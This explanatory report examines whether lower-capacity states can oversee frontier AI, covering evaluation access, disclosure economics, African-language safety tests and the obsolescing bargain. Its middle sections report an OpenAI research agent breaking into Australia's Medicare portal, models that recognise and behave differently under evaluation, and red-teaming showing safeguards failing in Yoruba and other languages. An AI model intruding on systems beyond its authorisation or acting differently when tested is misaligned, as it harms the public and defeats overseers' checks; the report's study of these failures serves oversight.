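# Can States with Limited Technical Capacity Oversee Frontier AI Deployments?

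## What does it take for a state to oversee frontier AI?

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, called providers and based mostly in the United States and China, build these models and offer them to individuals, businesses and governments around the world. The country where a provider has its headquarters is its home state, and any other country where people use its products is a host state. Nearly every government deals with frontier AI only as a host.

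AI use has spread much faster than the ability to examine AI systems. Six months after ChatGPT's release, half of its traffic came from middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (Dias, 2026) reports that India and Brazil now have the second- and third-largest shares of ChatGPT visitors worldwide, at 16 and 5.8 percent.

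Specialists examine a model by running evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an evaluation from July 2026, in which the British and American government testing bodies assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They gave it a simulated corporate network to break into, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest of them succeeded six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

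The testers ran the American models with some safeguards switched off to find the upper limit of their abilities. An ordinary customer cannot do that, so a government that wants the same measurement needs the provider's cooperation as well as its own engineers. Technical capacity therefore means having staff, computing power, access to the models and sound methods. Dias, who interviewed 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa, found shortages of most of these. Access to a closed model through its paid interface can cost a tester thousands of dollars. A finance ministry could easily afford that, but a university group might not. Skilled people and computing power are harder to get, and Dias cites an estimate that three-quarters of the world's clusters of AI chips are in the United States.

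### Four forms of deployment

Deployment means making a model available for use in a country. How a provider does it decides whom the government can reach.

A consumer app such as ChatGPT runs on the provider's servers, usually abroad, and the provider may have no office or staff in the country. The government can order internet operators to block the app, but users can get round the block with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) points out that even China's national firewall does not cut off access completely.

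Local companies use a developer interface to connect their own products to the same remote model, as a bank might for its customer-service chatbot. This gives the government domestic companies to regulate. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a classification of ways to govern AI systems once they are in use, a national regulator has direct authority over the businesses and users inside its territory, but none over a foreign provider that does not sell there.

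A government service can also use a model, for instance to answer questions about benefits or help nurses with diagnoses. The state is then the customer, so it can write conditions into the contract or decline to sign.

Finally, a model may run in a local data centre, where officials can inspect the building and apply national law to its operator. Once a foreign company has sunk money into such a site, bargaining power may also shift toward the host state, as in Raymond Vernon's "obsolescing bargain". However, Dias counts only 33 countries that host data centres able to train or run AI models. Some of these sites run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so the state may control the machines without dealing with the provider.

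A country can have the same model in all four forms at once. A health ministry may have a strict contract for its diagnostic tool but no say over the consumer version that millions of citizens use for medical questions.

### The tasks of oversight

To oversee a frontier AI system, however it is deployed, a state has to learn what the system does, set terms for its use, check that the provider keeps to them, and impose consequences if it does not.

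The tasks call for different skills and resources. To learn what a system does, a state needs evaluators, or evidence from someone who has them. Setting terms takes legal authority or bargaining power, and a competent lawyer with no knowledge of machine learning can draft a clause requiring a provider to report serious incidents within three days. Checking compliance can be trivial or very hard, depending on what the provider promised. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety report, but only a skilled tester can establish whether its model reliably refuses to help with a cyberattack. To impose consequences, a state must be able to withhold something the provider wants to keep, such as a contract, a licence or access to a market.

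A state can do one oversight task well but not another. A telecommunications regulator may be able to block a chatbot within a day even if nobody in the government knows how the chatbot responds to requests for dangerous information.

Oversight is meaningful if it changes what the provider does and the state can tell whether it did. Suppose a ministry gets a provider to promise better safety filters in the national language. If nobody can show the ministry whether the filters exist, the ministry does not have meaningful oversight, even if the provider kept its promise. A change that the provider would have made anyway does not count either. Under this standard, the state could rely on its own evaluators, a neighbouring state's evaluators, or a record that the provider cannot easily fake.

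Many governments have some knowledge of frontier AI but no way to use it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reviews the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Almost every evaluation body in the review lacked the power to act on its findings, so any change depends on the provider's willingness to make it. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

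### How capacity differs between states

As a large middle-income market, India has leverage when it sets terms for AI providers or threatens consequences. A provider that lost access to India would lose a sizeable part of its users, and the country has engineers who can build their own tests. But the size of the market does not help officials find out how a model behaves.

Singapore has the opposite profile. It runs a testing programme for generative AI, and its government can afford evaluators and knows how to use them. According to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, it was also a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. But a provider could give up Singapore's few million users without losing much, so the state has to rely more on its reputation and on companies' interest in working with it.

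A small, poor state has neither advantage. It can still pass laws, refuse contracts and order a block, but a block may hurt its own students and businesses more than it hurts the provider. Abungu and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that they knew of no regulator in the Global South (roughly, developing countries) that had investigated the use of AI in its own society. They blamed a lack of expertise and money, and the many other problems these governments must deal with first.

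### The 2026 readiness assessment

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) gives figures on these capacities. The conference is a China-based international organisation, and researchers from Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance were prominent in the writing group. The group selected 24 countries to cover different levels of development and approaches to governance, and also considered how much public information was available.

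For each country, the researchers looked for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a law requires companies to report AI incidents. They used the answers to place the country in one of five tiers (S, A, B, C and D, from highest to lowest) on each of 22 capacities, and treated the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements". They did not give any country an overall score or rank. The facts about laws and institutions are as of 31 August 2026.

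Set beside the four tasks of oversight, the main results look like this:

| Oversight task | Capacity assessed | Share of the 24 countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what a system does | Adversarial testing, system-level evaluation and safety auditing | Under 40% |
| Setting terms | Laws, policies and ethical rules | Over half |
| Checking that terms are kept | Independent verification and continuous compliance review | Over 40% |
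| Checking that terms are kept | Reporting of incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Imposing consequences | Risk mitigation, permission limits and control of deployment | About a fifth |

Rules are more common than the means to apply them. At most nine of the 24 countries sampled have those means, even though the sample includes the United States, China and the United Kingdom.

The scoring rules inflate some of these shares. For testing, the researchers counted results from any domestic institution, and their sources included companies' reports on their own models. A country can therefore score well because a local firm tested its own product, even if the government has no testers. For compliance review, a voluntary certification scheme that has published some findings can be enough.

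The low figure for control of deployment, by contrast, understates how many states have this power, because it mainly reflects how often they have used it. To reach the top two tiers, a country must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A government that could block an app under its telecommunications law, but has never done so, does not qualify for either tier.

The World Internet Conference sample includes few poorer countries. Of its 24 countries, thirteen are high-income and eight are upper-middle-income. Only Egypt, Ethiopia and India represent the lower-middle- and low-income groups, and India is too large to be typical of them. Ethiopia and South Africa are the only countries from sub-Saharan Africa. The sample omits Nigeria and Kenya, although Kenya was a founding member of the same testing network as Singapore. Schwab and colleagues count the rules that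 Kenya and Nigeria are drafting among the most demanding for providers in their own study. The World Internet Conference researchers caution against extending their findings to other countries. Since they favoured countries with accessible public records, the typical poor state probably has less capacity than the three in the sample.

### Whether host states should try

Abungu and colleagues, writing for the Canadian think tank CIGI, argue that developing countries have more to lose from advanced AI than the countries that build it. Many of their economies depend on inexpensive labour that AI could replace. Their courts and civil-society groups are often too weak to restrain a government that uses AI for surveillance. Surveys also find that people in several of these countries trust AI more than people in rich countries do, which could make them easier to manipulate. Brookings' *AI safety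 and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* similarly argues that the risks will probably fall hardest on the states least able to absorb a shock.

A state can be badly exposed to the risks of AI and still gain little from testing models itself. Abungu and colleagues expect domestic measures to have only limited effect, because people can access the software across borders. They want governments to appoint expert study groups, form coalitions and put pressure on the leading companies while the technology is still in development.

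A more direct reason for local testing is that tests designed elsewhere can miss local faults. Dias describes a widely used bias test that covers race, religion, gender and several other categories but omits caste, a common ground of discrimination in India. To fix this, evaluators there had to rework the questions by hand, have people check that each one made sense in India, translate them into seven languages and devise new scoring methods before running any experiments. A testing body in London or Washington has little reason to do that work.

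Home governments also have their own priorities. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required the American company Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The order concerned access to models, not the sharing of test results, but a host state that leaves all testing to the home state also depends on that government's goodwill.

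The opposing view is that testing should be done in the countries where the providers are based. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, comes closest to this view, though he criticises the hope of steering how companies develop their models and does not object to testing itself. He expects that the US administration would side with developers against any European rule that became seriously burdensome, and that smaller states would be even less able to hold out. He argues that the AI safety movement's few experts, limited funds and political credibility would do more good outside the United States and China if used for resilience, meaning defences against misuse and protection for workers whose income moves to foreign AI companies. The World Bank also advises developing countries to begin with voluntary industry standards and to use existing laws where markets fail to protect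 people. Duplication is another practical concern, as CEPA describes the many national and international testing efforts as a "cacophony".

How much a host state loses by leaving testing to others depends on what is being tested. Schwab and colleagues explain that a model acquires its dangerous capabilities in training and that every product built on it inherits them. A model that can break into a corporate network in a British laboratory can also do so in Malawi, so repeating the test there would be a poor use of scarce engineers. The host state loses more when it relies on others to test for problems that depend on local society and language, such as caste bias or safeguards that work in English but fail in Amharic.

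Testing is only one of the four tasks. If Britain evaluates a model, Kenya still has to put conditions into its ministries' contracts and penalise providers that break them. *Beyond Training* assigns verification to multilateral bodies, as the work they do best, and direct enforcement to national regulators. That division would suit a state without evaluators, provided it receives the test results.

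## What can a government without evaluators not find out?

Test results from abroad help a government only with the questions the foreign testers asked. A government without its own evaluators may not know how capable or safe a model is when it goes on sale, a problem economists call hidden quality. It may not know what the provider does afterwards (hidden action), such as whether the next update loosens a filter. It may also not know how the model behaves in the country's own languages and institutions, and the provider may not know either.

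Each gap needs its own remedy. A provider that has measured its model's hacking ability can give the government the results. A promise about future updates means little unless someone keeps checking that the provider honors it. If nobody has tested the model in Amharic, pressing the provider for results won't help until someone runs the tests.

### Why hidden quality can ruin a market

George Akerlof analysed hidden quality in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using second-hand cars as his example. Sellers know how good their cars are and buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from zero to $2,000, and each car is worth one and a half times as much to buyers. Both sides could gain from the sale of every car. But at a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth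 an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers refuse to pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better cars withdraw, and the remaining cars are worth an average of only about $560 to buyers. The same thing happens at every lower price, until no cars are sold.

AI safeguards cost providers money. Suppose one provider pays native speakers to build and check safeguards in Amharic, while its rival merely claims to have done so. An Ethiopian ministry that cannot tell the difference will not pay extra for the real safeguards, so the honest provider earns nothing from the expense and has a reason to stop.

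The AI market is unlikely to collapse like the used-car market in Akerlof's model. Providers sell largely the same models worldwide, and a scandal in a rich country would cost them far more than one ministry's contract is worth. Akerlof pointed to brand names, guarantees and licensing as remedies. A provider's reputation protects users in small countries from faults that customers elsewhere would also notice, such as a model that leaks passwords, but it offers much less protection from faults that appear only in a language few paying customers speak.

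### When companies reveal quality by choice

In separate 1981 articles, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave a reason to expect buyers to learn the truth anyway. For example, five providers might have safeguards that block 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent of harmful requests. A ministry cannot measure these figures, but each provider can prove its own. If all five stay silent, the ministry's best guess for each is the average, 50 percent, so the two best providers gain by publishing. The remaining three average 30 percent, which gives the provider at 50 a reason to publish. The last two average 20 percent, so the provider at 30 publishes as well. The ministry can then identify the worst provider even if it stays silent.

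This argument relies on conditions that a state with little technical capacity often cannot meet. If it worked for frontier AI, a government would need neither evaluators nor a disclosure law, because it would only have to assume the worst of any company that kept quiet.

Providers must not be able to get away with lying. Grossman assumed that buyers could check a claim after the purchase. A car buyer soon finds out if the car does not start, but a ministry may never discover that a filter blocks only 40 percent of harmful requests when the provider claimed 90 percent.

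Voluntary disclosure also depends on officials being able to tell a strong safety report from a weak one. If they can't, the best provider gains nothing by publishing, and the others face no pressure to follow. Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty showed in a 2003 model that sellers may withhold information when too few of their customers can understand it.

Even an audience that understands the reports may be too trusting when there is no report. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player knew a secret number and could either reveal it or stay silent, and the other had to guess it. Players tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones, but their partners still guessed too high when they heard nothing.

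Finally, the audience must know that the provider has the information. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that silence is ambiguous if a company may have nothing to report. This is usually the case for local languages. A provider that publishes no results for Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi, may be hiding bad results, but more likely it never ran the test.

Readers in other countries make up for some of these weaknesses. Providers still have reason to publish what British testers and large corporate customers want to know. Malawi's government can read the same reports for free, but few of those testers and customers ask about Chichewa.

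### What evaluators can learn at each level of access

A government that does hire evaluators can learn only as much as their access to the system allows.

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public use of an app | How the product currently answers an ordinary user | Reliable failure rates; which model version or filter produced an answer |
| Developer interface | Failure rates over thousands of requests; differences between languages | The consumer app's own filters and instructions; abilities that safeguards conceal |
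| Interface with safeguards switched off | How dangerous the model's abilities could be in the wrong hands | How well the safeguards work in the product on sale |
| Model internals (the parameters, and the activity inside the model as it runs) | Whether retraining brings back behaviour that safety training suppressed; signs that the model has recognised a test | What the provider does with the model elsewhere |
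| Company records and staff | Training methods, internal test results, incidents and later changes | Anything the company never measured or recorded |

Evaluators need only the public version of a chatbot to find out whether it gives dangerous medical advice in Hausa. If they suspect that a model is concealing an ability, they need to examine its internals. Only company records can show whether managers ignored a warning from their own testers.

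A government can get some of this access without relying on the provider. Dias distinguishes testing a model from testing the whole system built on it, which includes filters, instructions and any additional training. Developing countries often use applications built on open-weight models from abroad, so a test of the original model can miss faults that a local contractor introduced. A health ministry that commissions a diagnostic tool can demand access to the finished system in its contract. It can also download an open-weight model and examine its internals without the provider's permission. But Dias estimates that a standard evaluation of a medium-sized or large model takes at least four to eight specialised AI chips, and the largest models may require dozens.

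### Why a passed test does not prove safety

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 1,000 harmful requests and it refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the probability of 1,000 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)^1000. This probability falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.3 percent, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below that. A million similar requests could still produce as many as 3,000 harmful answers. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones, but attackers look for wording that the testers did not try.

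Tests of dangerous abilities have a similar weakness. If a model fails to break into a simulated network, the evaluators know only that it failed with the tools, instructions and time they gave it. Someone with better tools might get further. The provider can also change the model or its filters the day after the test.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test. Volkswagen programmed some diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted, but language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models could tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

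A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and an evaluator who sees only its answers cannot rule this out. In 2025, Anthropic investigated this in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal signals associated with being in a test. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some scenarios. A government with access only to the developer interface could not have run that experiment.

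### The assurance divide

Dias uses "assurance" to mean assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the result. Spending on it varies widely between countries. According to her 2026 study for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, India initially allocated about $2 million to trust and safety, and Brazil about $7 million. In 2025, the US AI safety institute received $82 million, the UK's $65 million, the EU's $51 million and Canada's $36.5 million.

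Running a large set of existing tests costs much less than these budgets. Stanford University's HELM project compared 30 models in 42 scenarios. Access to the closed models cost $38,001, and the open ones took about 19,500 hours on AI chips. Dias found that renting such chips on Google's cloud costs about $500 to $64,000 a month, depending on performance.

Tests that suit the country are harder to obtain. The Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech brought together Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists and members of affected communities to write about a thousand prompts on hate speech and sex crimes. People reviewed and translated every prompt. India has 22 official languages, and much of this work would have to be repeated for each of the others.

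Privacy law can add to the cost. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, had to leave data on local devices and use complex cryptography to comply with rules there and in neighbouring countries. Dias thinks anonymising the data could have protected people just as well for much less money.

Commercial demand for testers is also low. One interviewee told Dias that the companies in developing countries that do test their systems mostly have international clients and are responding to rules such as the EU's AI Act. Dias's interviewees work in assurance and would benefit from more spending on it, so their account calls for some caution, although the budget figures do not depend on their opinions.

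### Safeguards in African languages

Researchers have begun to measure how reliably models refuse harmful requests in West African languages, which providers may not know. In *LSR* (2026), Faruna sent a model matching harmful requests in English and four West African languages. The model refused about 90 percent of the requests in English, but between 35 and 55 percent in the other languages. The study tested only one model on a small set of requests and relied on automated scoring.

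A refusal rate on its own can also mislead, because a model that does not understand a request may neither refuse it nor give useful help. For *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote or adapted 400 harmful requests in English, covering hate speech, dangerous instructions, political manipulation and ethnic stereotypes, and translated them into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers per language then judged separately whether each of six models had understood the request and whether its answer was harmful.

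Some models refused up to 69 percent of the requests in English, but refusals fell as low as zero in Yoruba, mainly because the models often did not understand the language. Aya 101, a model trained on 101 languages, understood only 28 percent of the Yoruba requests. Poor comprehension reduced the number of harmful answers, which made the models look safer than they were. Even so, GPT-4o Mini's rate of harmful answers was 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English.

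All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are a poor guide to the systems on sale in late 2026. The effect of poor comprehension is a more lasting concern, because a new model that understands Yoruba better but has had no extra safety training in it may give people more harmful help than the old one. The requests in this study stated their harmful purpose openly, which should have made them easy to recognise.

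*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) was a broader test, with about 2,000 prompts in each of ten African languages. Each scenario came with two harmful and two harmless requests, so a model could not score well by refusing everything. The researchers tested whether open and closed models refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones. The models scored below 60 percent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. When a model did not help with a harmful request, it had often given a garbled answer rather than a proper refusal.

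The team also tested guardrail models, separate programs that screen for unsafe requests. Nearly half of them scored 53 percent or less at telling safe requests from unsafe ones in the African languages. The test had about equal numbers of each, so guessing would have scored about 50 percent.

The method has weaknesses. Grok 3, an AI model, wrote the scenarios and requests, and Google's software translated them, although native speakers reviewed the work. Another AI model judged the answers, and people checked a sample. Anyanwu and colleagues warn that such judges are unreliable in languages they handle poorly. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compared refusals in English and Somali, also used an AI judge, and an author who speaks Somali checked some of its decisions.

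Still, researchers got most of these results without special access from the providers, using downloadable models and ordinary paid interfaces. People who knew the languages were harder to find. The gaps also look fixable. Azime and colleagues trained small guardrail models on their own data, and these performed about as well as models up to thirty times larger.

### The Medicare breach

Hidden action is harder to detect, even for a rich country. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) is based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case that the government later released.

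OpenAI was running the agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, the agent turned to the Medicare portal. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

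OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September they emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there noticed the message a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email.

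The prime minister's office learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI documented what its agent had done up to 54 days after the breach, then took at least 29 more days to tell anyone in Australia. The news took another nine days to pass through the government to the prime minister's office. A reporting deadline that began when OpenAI discovered the breach could have shortened only the company's delay in telling Australia.

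Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may have been compromised. OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It noted that developers know the most about how their models behave, but that even they do not know the full extent of the risks.

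More evaluators in Canberra would probably not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI had not deployed the agent in Australia, so the government had no product to test, contract to enforce or app to block. But the agent was operating on a government server, which gave Australia one source of evidence independent of OpenAI. Closer monitoring of that server might have exposed the intrusion sooner, although officials would still have needed OpenAI's records to learn what the agent's task had been. Ordinary security engineers can carry out PM&C's advice to replace old technology and connect fewer systems to the internet.

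## What is the obsolescing bargain, and when has it held?

A government that knows much less than a foreign company can still get good terms from it if the company would lose a lot by leaving. Raymond Vernon built a theory around this in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), which applied the idea to natural resources, as Eden (2000) explains in *The realist adjusts the sails*. A mining or oil company usually began with generous terms, but some years later the government would ask for more and the company could do little to resist. Vernon called the original deal an obsolescing bargain.

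### How bargaining power shifts

In Vernon's model, the company has the advantage at the start. It can choose among several countries, and the government may have nobody who can find the ore, dig it out and sell it abroad. Neither side knows how much the mine will earn. The government offers low taxes and other concessions to attract the company.

The company then spends its money on shafts, a railway and a smelter, which it cannot take elsewhere. Eden, Lenway and Schuler compare such assets to hostages in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. The company could easily threaten to leave before construction, but now it would have to abandon most of what it has built.

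Uncertainty also falls once the mine is running. People argue about its tax rate only if it succeeds. The low taxes that persuaded the company to take a risk then begin to look too generous, especially when voters can see large profits going abroad.

Meanwhile, the host country learns. *Multinational Corporations and the Politics of Dependence* (Moran, 1975), a study of copper in Chile, described a learning curve on which a country moves from monitoring a foreign-run industry to running parts of it. Early on, officials might learn to check the price at which a company sells copper to its own subsidiary abroad, which lets them tax the company more accurately. Later, the country may have enough engineers and managers to keep a mine going, which makes a threat to take over the mine believable.

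The government then reopens the deal. It may raise taxes, take a share of the ownership, or demand that the company process more of the ore locally. In the extreme case, it expropriates the mine. The company will put up with a lot as long as staying is more profitable than leaving.

Vernon did not think the shift was permanent. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) reports his argument that companies regained their initial advantage when an industry's technology became more demanding or its efficient scale grew. This happened to some extent in oil, when production moved into deep water and governments again needed the foreign companies' skills.

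### The bargaining formula

A simple formula from bargaining theory shows how much each of these changes is worth. Each side first gets its fallback, which is what it would have without an agreement. The two then split the remaining value equally:

host's share = host's fallback + ½ × (joint value − host's fallback − firm's fallback)

The joint value is what the project is worth to both sides together. The equal split comes from a solution the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, in which the parties choose the terms that maximise the product of their gains over their fallbacks. If they are dividing a fixed sum of money and value it the same way, that product is largest when the two gains are equal.

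The figures below are illustrative and describe a mine with a joint value of 100.

| | Before entry | After construction |
|---|---|---|
| Joint value | 100 | 100 |
| Firm's fallback | 60 | 10 |
| Host's fallback | 10 | 20 |
| Value left to split | 30 | 70 |
| Host's share | 25 | 55 |
| Firm's share | 75 | 45 |

Before entry, the firm could earn 60 by investing in another country. The host could get 10 by leaving the deposit to small local miners. After construction, the firm could recover only 10 by selling its movable equipment, while the host could earn 20 by running the mine with inexperienced staff. The host's share rises from 25 to 55, although the mine is worth no more than before.

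Most of that increase comes from the firm's weaker position. The host gets half of (joint value + host's fallback − firm's fallback), so each side gains half a point for every point that its own fallback rises or the other's falls. The firm's fallback dropped by 50, which gave the host 25. The host's own fallback rose by 10, which gave it another 5. Even if the host had learned nothing, it would have received 50. If it had gone further along Moran's learning curve and could earn 40 from the mine by itself, it would get 65.

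The formula assumes that both sides know the joint value and each other's fallbacks, but a state with few experts often doesn't know them. If officials thought the finished mine was worth only 70, they would calculate their share as 40 and leave the firm with an extra 15. The host still has bargaining power, but ignorance makes it harder to use.

### Why a firm may refuse to invest

In the example, the firm ends up with 45, although it could have earned 60 elsewhere. A firm that expects this outcome will not build the mine. The host then gets its original fallback of 10 instead of the 25 in the first agreement, so its future bargaining power leaves it worse off.

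Economists call this the hold-up problem. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* (Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, 2015) uses it to explain Vernon's model. In its version, both sides would get nothing without a deal before the investment, and they agree to share the profits equally. Once the firm has invested, a breakdown in negotiations would cost it the investment and leave the host with the assets. If the host renegotiates then, the firm gets less than half of the profits.

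The firm could still accept some renegotiation. If it received 75 percent of the value of the first half of the mine's output and 45 percent of the second, it would average 60 percent, which is what it could earn elsewhere. It will therefore want the original terms to last for more than half of the mine's life, or a promise that later terms will be less harsh. A promise by the state never to take more than 40 percent would leave both sides at least as well off as having no mine, but the firm has to believe it.

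Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal give another reason to doubt such promises. A poor country may agree to let a large share of the profits go abroad because the firm will invest more if it can keep more. As the country's infrastructure and workforce improve, it needs the firm less and would prefer to keep a larger share itself. A fixed agreement that suited the country when it signed will come to seem too generous to the firm, even if the price of the mineral never changes.

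Among other protections, firms ask for stability clauses, which freeze the tax rules, and sometimes other laws, that apply to a project. Mongolia's 1997 mining law provided for agreements of this kind, which typically last 20 to 60 years. They can also hinder later protections for the public. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal mention conflicts in countries that introduced their first environmental laws after signing mining contracts, and then found that the main polluters were exempt.

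These clauses have not always prevented governments from changing the terms. When metal prices boomed, Mongolia introduced a windfall profits tax in 2006 and Zambia introduced one in 2008. A contract can name the courts of London or New York, but those courts have little power to punish a foreign state.

An investment treaty between the host and the firm's home country gives the firm stronger protection, usually by sending disputes to international arbitration. Host countries sign such treaties partly because they compete with one another for investment. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal illustrate the danger with ten countries. A country that signs gets a payoff of 9, and one that refuses gets a payoff equal to the number of countries that have not signed. If nobody signs, each country gets 10 and none gains by signing alone. But once any two have signed, the others get 8 if they hold out and 9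 if they join. All ten end up signing, and each gets 9 instead of 10. A country with rare minerals faces less pressure to sign, because firms have few other places to go.

A firm can also protect itself without a contract. It can begin with a small project and expand only while the government keeps its word. It can look for local partners who would suffer if the government broke the deal, or lobby its home government to pressure the host. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal point out that the firm also has a reason to interfere in the host's politics, including through bribes, to keep officials who are unlikely to reopen the agreement in power.

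### Expropriation in the 1970s and 1980s

The wave of nationalisations in the early 1970s seemed to support Vernon's argument. Governments across the developing world took over foreign mines, oil fields and plantations that they had once worked hard to attract.

*Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries* (Kennedy, 1992) analysed 598 acts of expropriation in 79 developing countries between 1960 and 1985. The number of acts began to rise by the mid-1960s, peaked in the 1970s and fell sharply between 1980 and 1985. One act covers all the firms a country seized in one industry in one year, so seizing a single giant oil company counts the same as seizing hundreds of small tea estates.

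Twenty-eight governments carried out 374 of the 598 acts. More than 300 governments held power in the 79 countries over the period, and many of them had foreign mines or factories they could have seized. If sunk investment were enough to cause expropriation, the acts should have been spread more evenly across governments.

Kennedy concluded from case studies that these governments were reacting against dependence on foreigners. Sixteen had come to power by force in countries where this dependence was strong, often dating from colonial times, and three more had taken over at independence after a violent struggle. Seven others with similar aims had won elections or led popular independence movements. The remaining two, in Morocco and in Trinidad and Tobago, seemed to be trying to win over radical opponents.

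Iran's seizure of foreign companies in 1979 and 1980 is hard to explain by bargaining alone. According to Kennedy, Iran under the Shah had regulated foreign companies about as effectively as any developing country. A government with that much control had little economic need to seize them, but the revolutionaries did so because they wanted the Shah's foreign allies out.

The decline in expropriation also has several possible explanations. Kennedy discusses four that Stephen Kobrin proposed in 1984. Governments had already nationalised most of the sensitive mining and oil industries by 1976, and memories of colonial rule were fading. Officials had become better at running industries and regulating companies. Many countries had also run up large debts and needed foreign capital.

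Better regulators and larger debts can both make expropriation less common, but they have opposite implications for a host state's bargaining power. A tax office that can check a mining company's accounts may collect most of the profit without taking over the mine, so a stronger host may seize less. A country that needs new loans may leave a company alone because the country is too weak to confront it. Expropriation counts cannot distinguish between these cases, and they also omit tax increases and contract renegotiations that stopped short of seizure.

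### Tests in manufacturing

To measure less dramatic outcomes, researchers mostly looked at ownership. In the 1970s and 1980s, many developing countries wanted local investors to own part of each foreign subsidiary, while the parent company often preferred full control. The stake it kept gives some idea of who prevailed. In Paul Beamish's survey of joint ventures, which Kobrin cites, 57 percent of respondents in developing countries said government pressure was a reason for sharing ownership, compared with 17 percent in developed countries.

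The measure has a weakness, because a company may not want full ownership. If the company hoped to own 100 percent and the government hoped it would own 50, a stake of 60 percent is closer to the government's goal. If they had hoped for 66 and 40 percent, the same stake would be closer to the company's goal.

Fagre and Wells (1982), in *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments*, tried to correct for this by comparing a company's stake in a subsidiary with its average stake in Europe, where governments generally did not restrict ownership. They also accounted for the typical stake American companies held in their subsidiaries in the same host country.

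They found that ownership appeared to depend on the company's level of technology, how much it tried to set its products apart, how many kinds of product it offered, how much of the subsidiary's output went to other parts of the company, and competition from other multinationals. Most of these factors affect how easily a host could replace the company. A government can find another firm to make ordinary soap, but it may have no other buyer for a part that fits only one company's engines.

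The size of the investment did not seem to matter. A simple version of Vernon's model predicts that it would, because a larger investment gives the government more to threaten. However, large projects tended to be in countries with lenient ownership rules, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. A larger project also gives the company more to bargain with.

Kobrin ran a broader test on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He started with large companies that made at least a fifth of their sales abroad, then excluded mining and oil firms and industries that mainly export, such as aircraft. When a company owns 100 percent of a subsidiary, the figure does not show whether it barely secured full ownership or could have won far more, so Kobrin used Tobit regression, which allows for such a ceiling. A third of the subsidiaries were in Mexico and Brazil,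 but he concluded that adjusting for these two countries did not change his findings.

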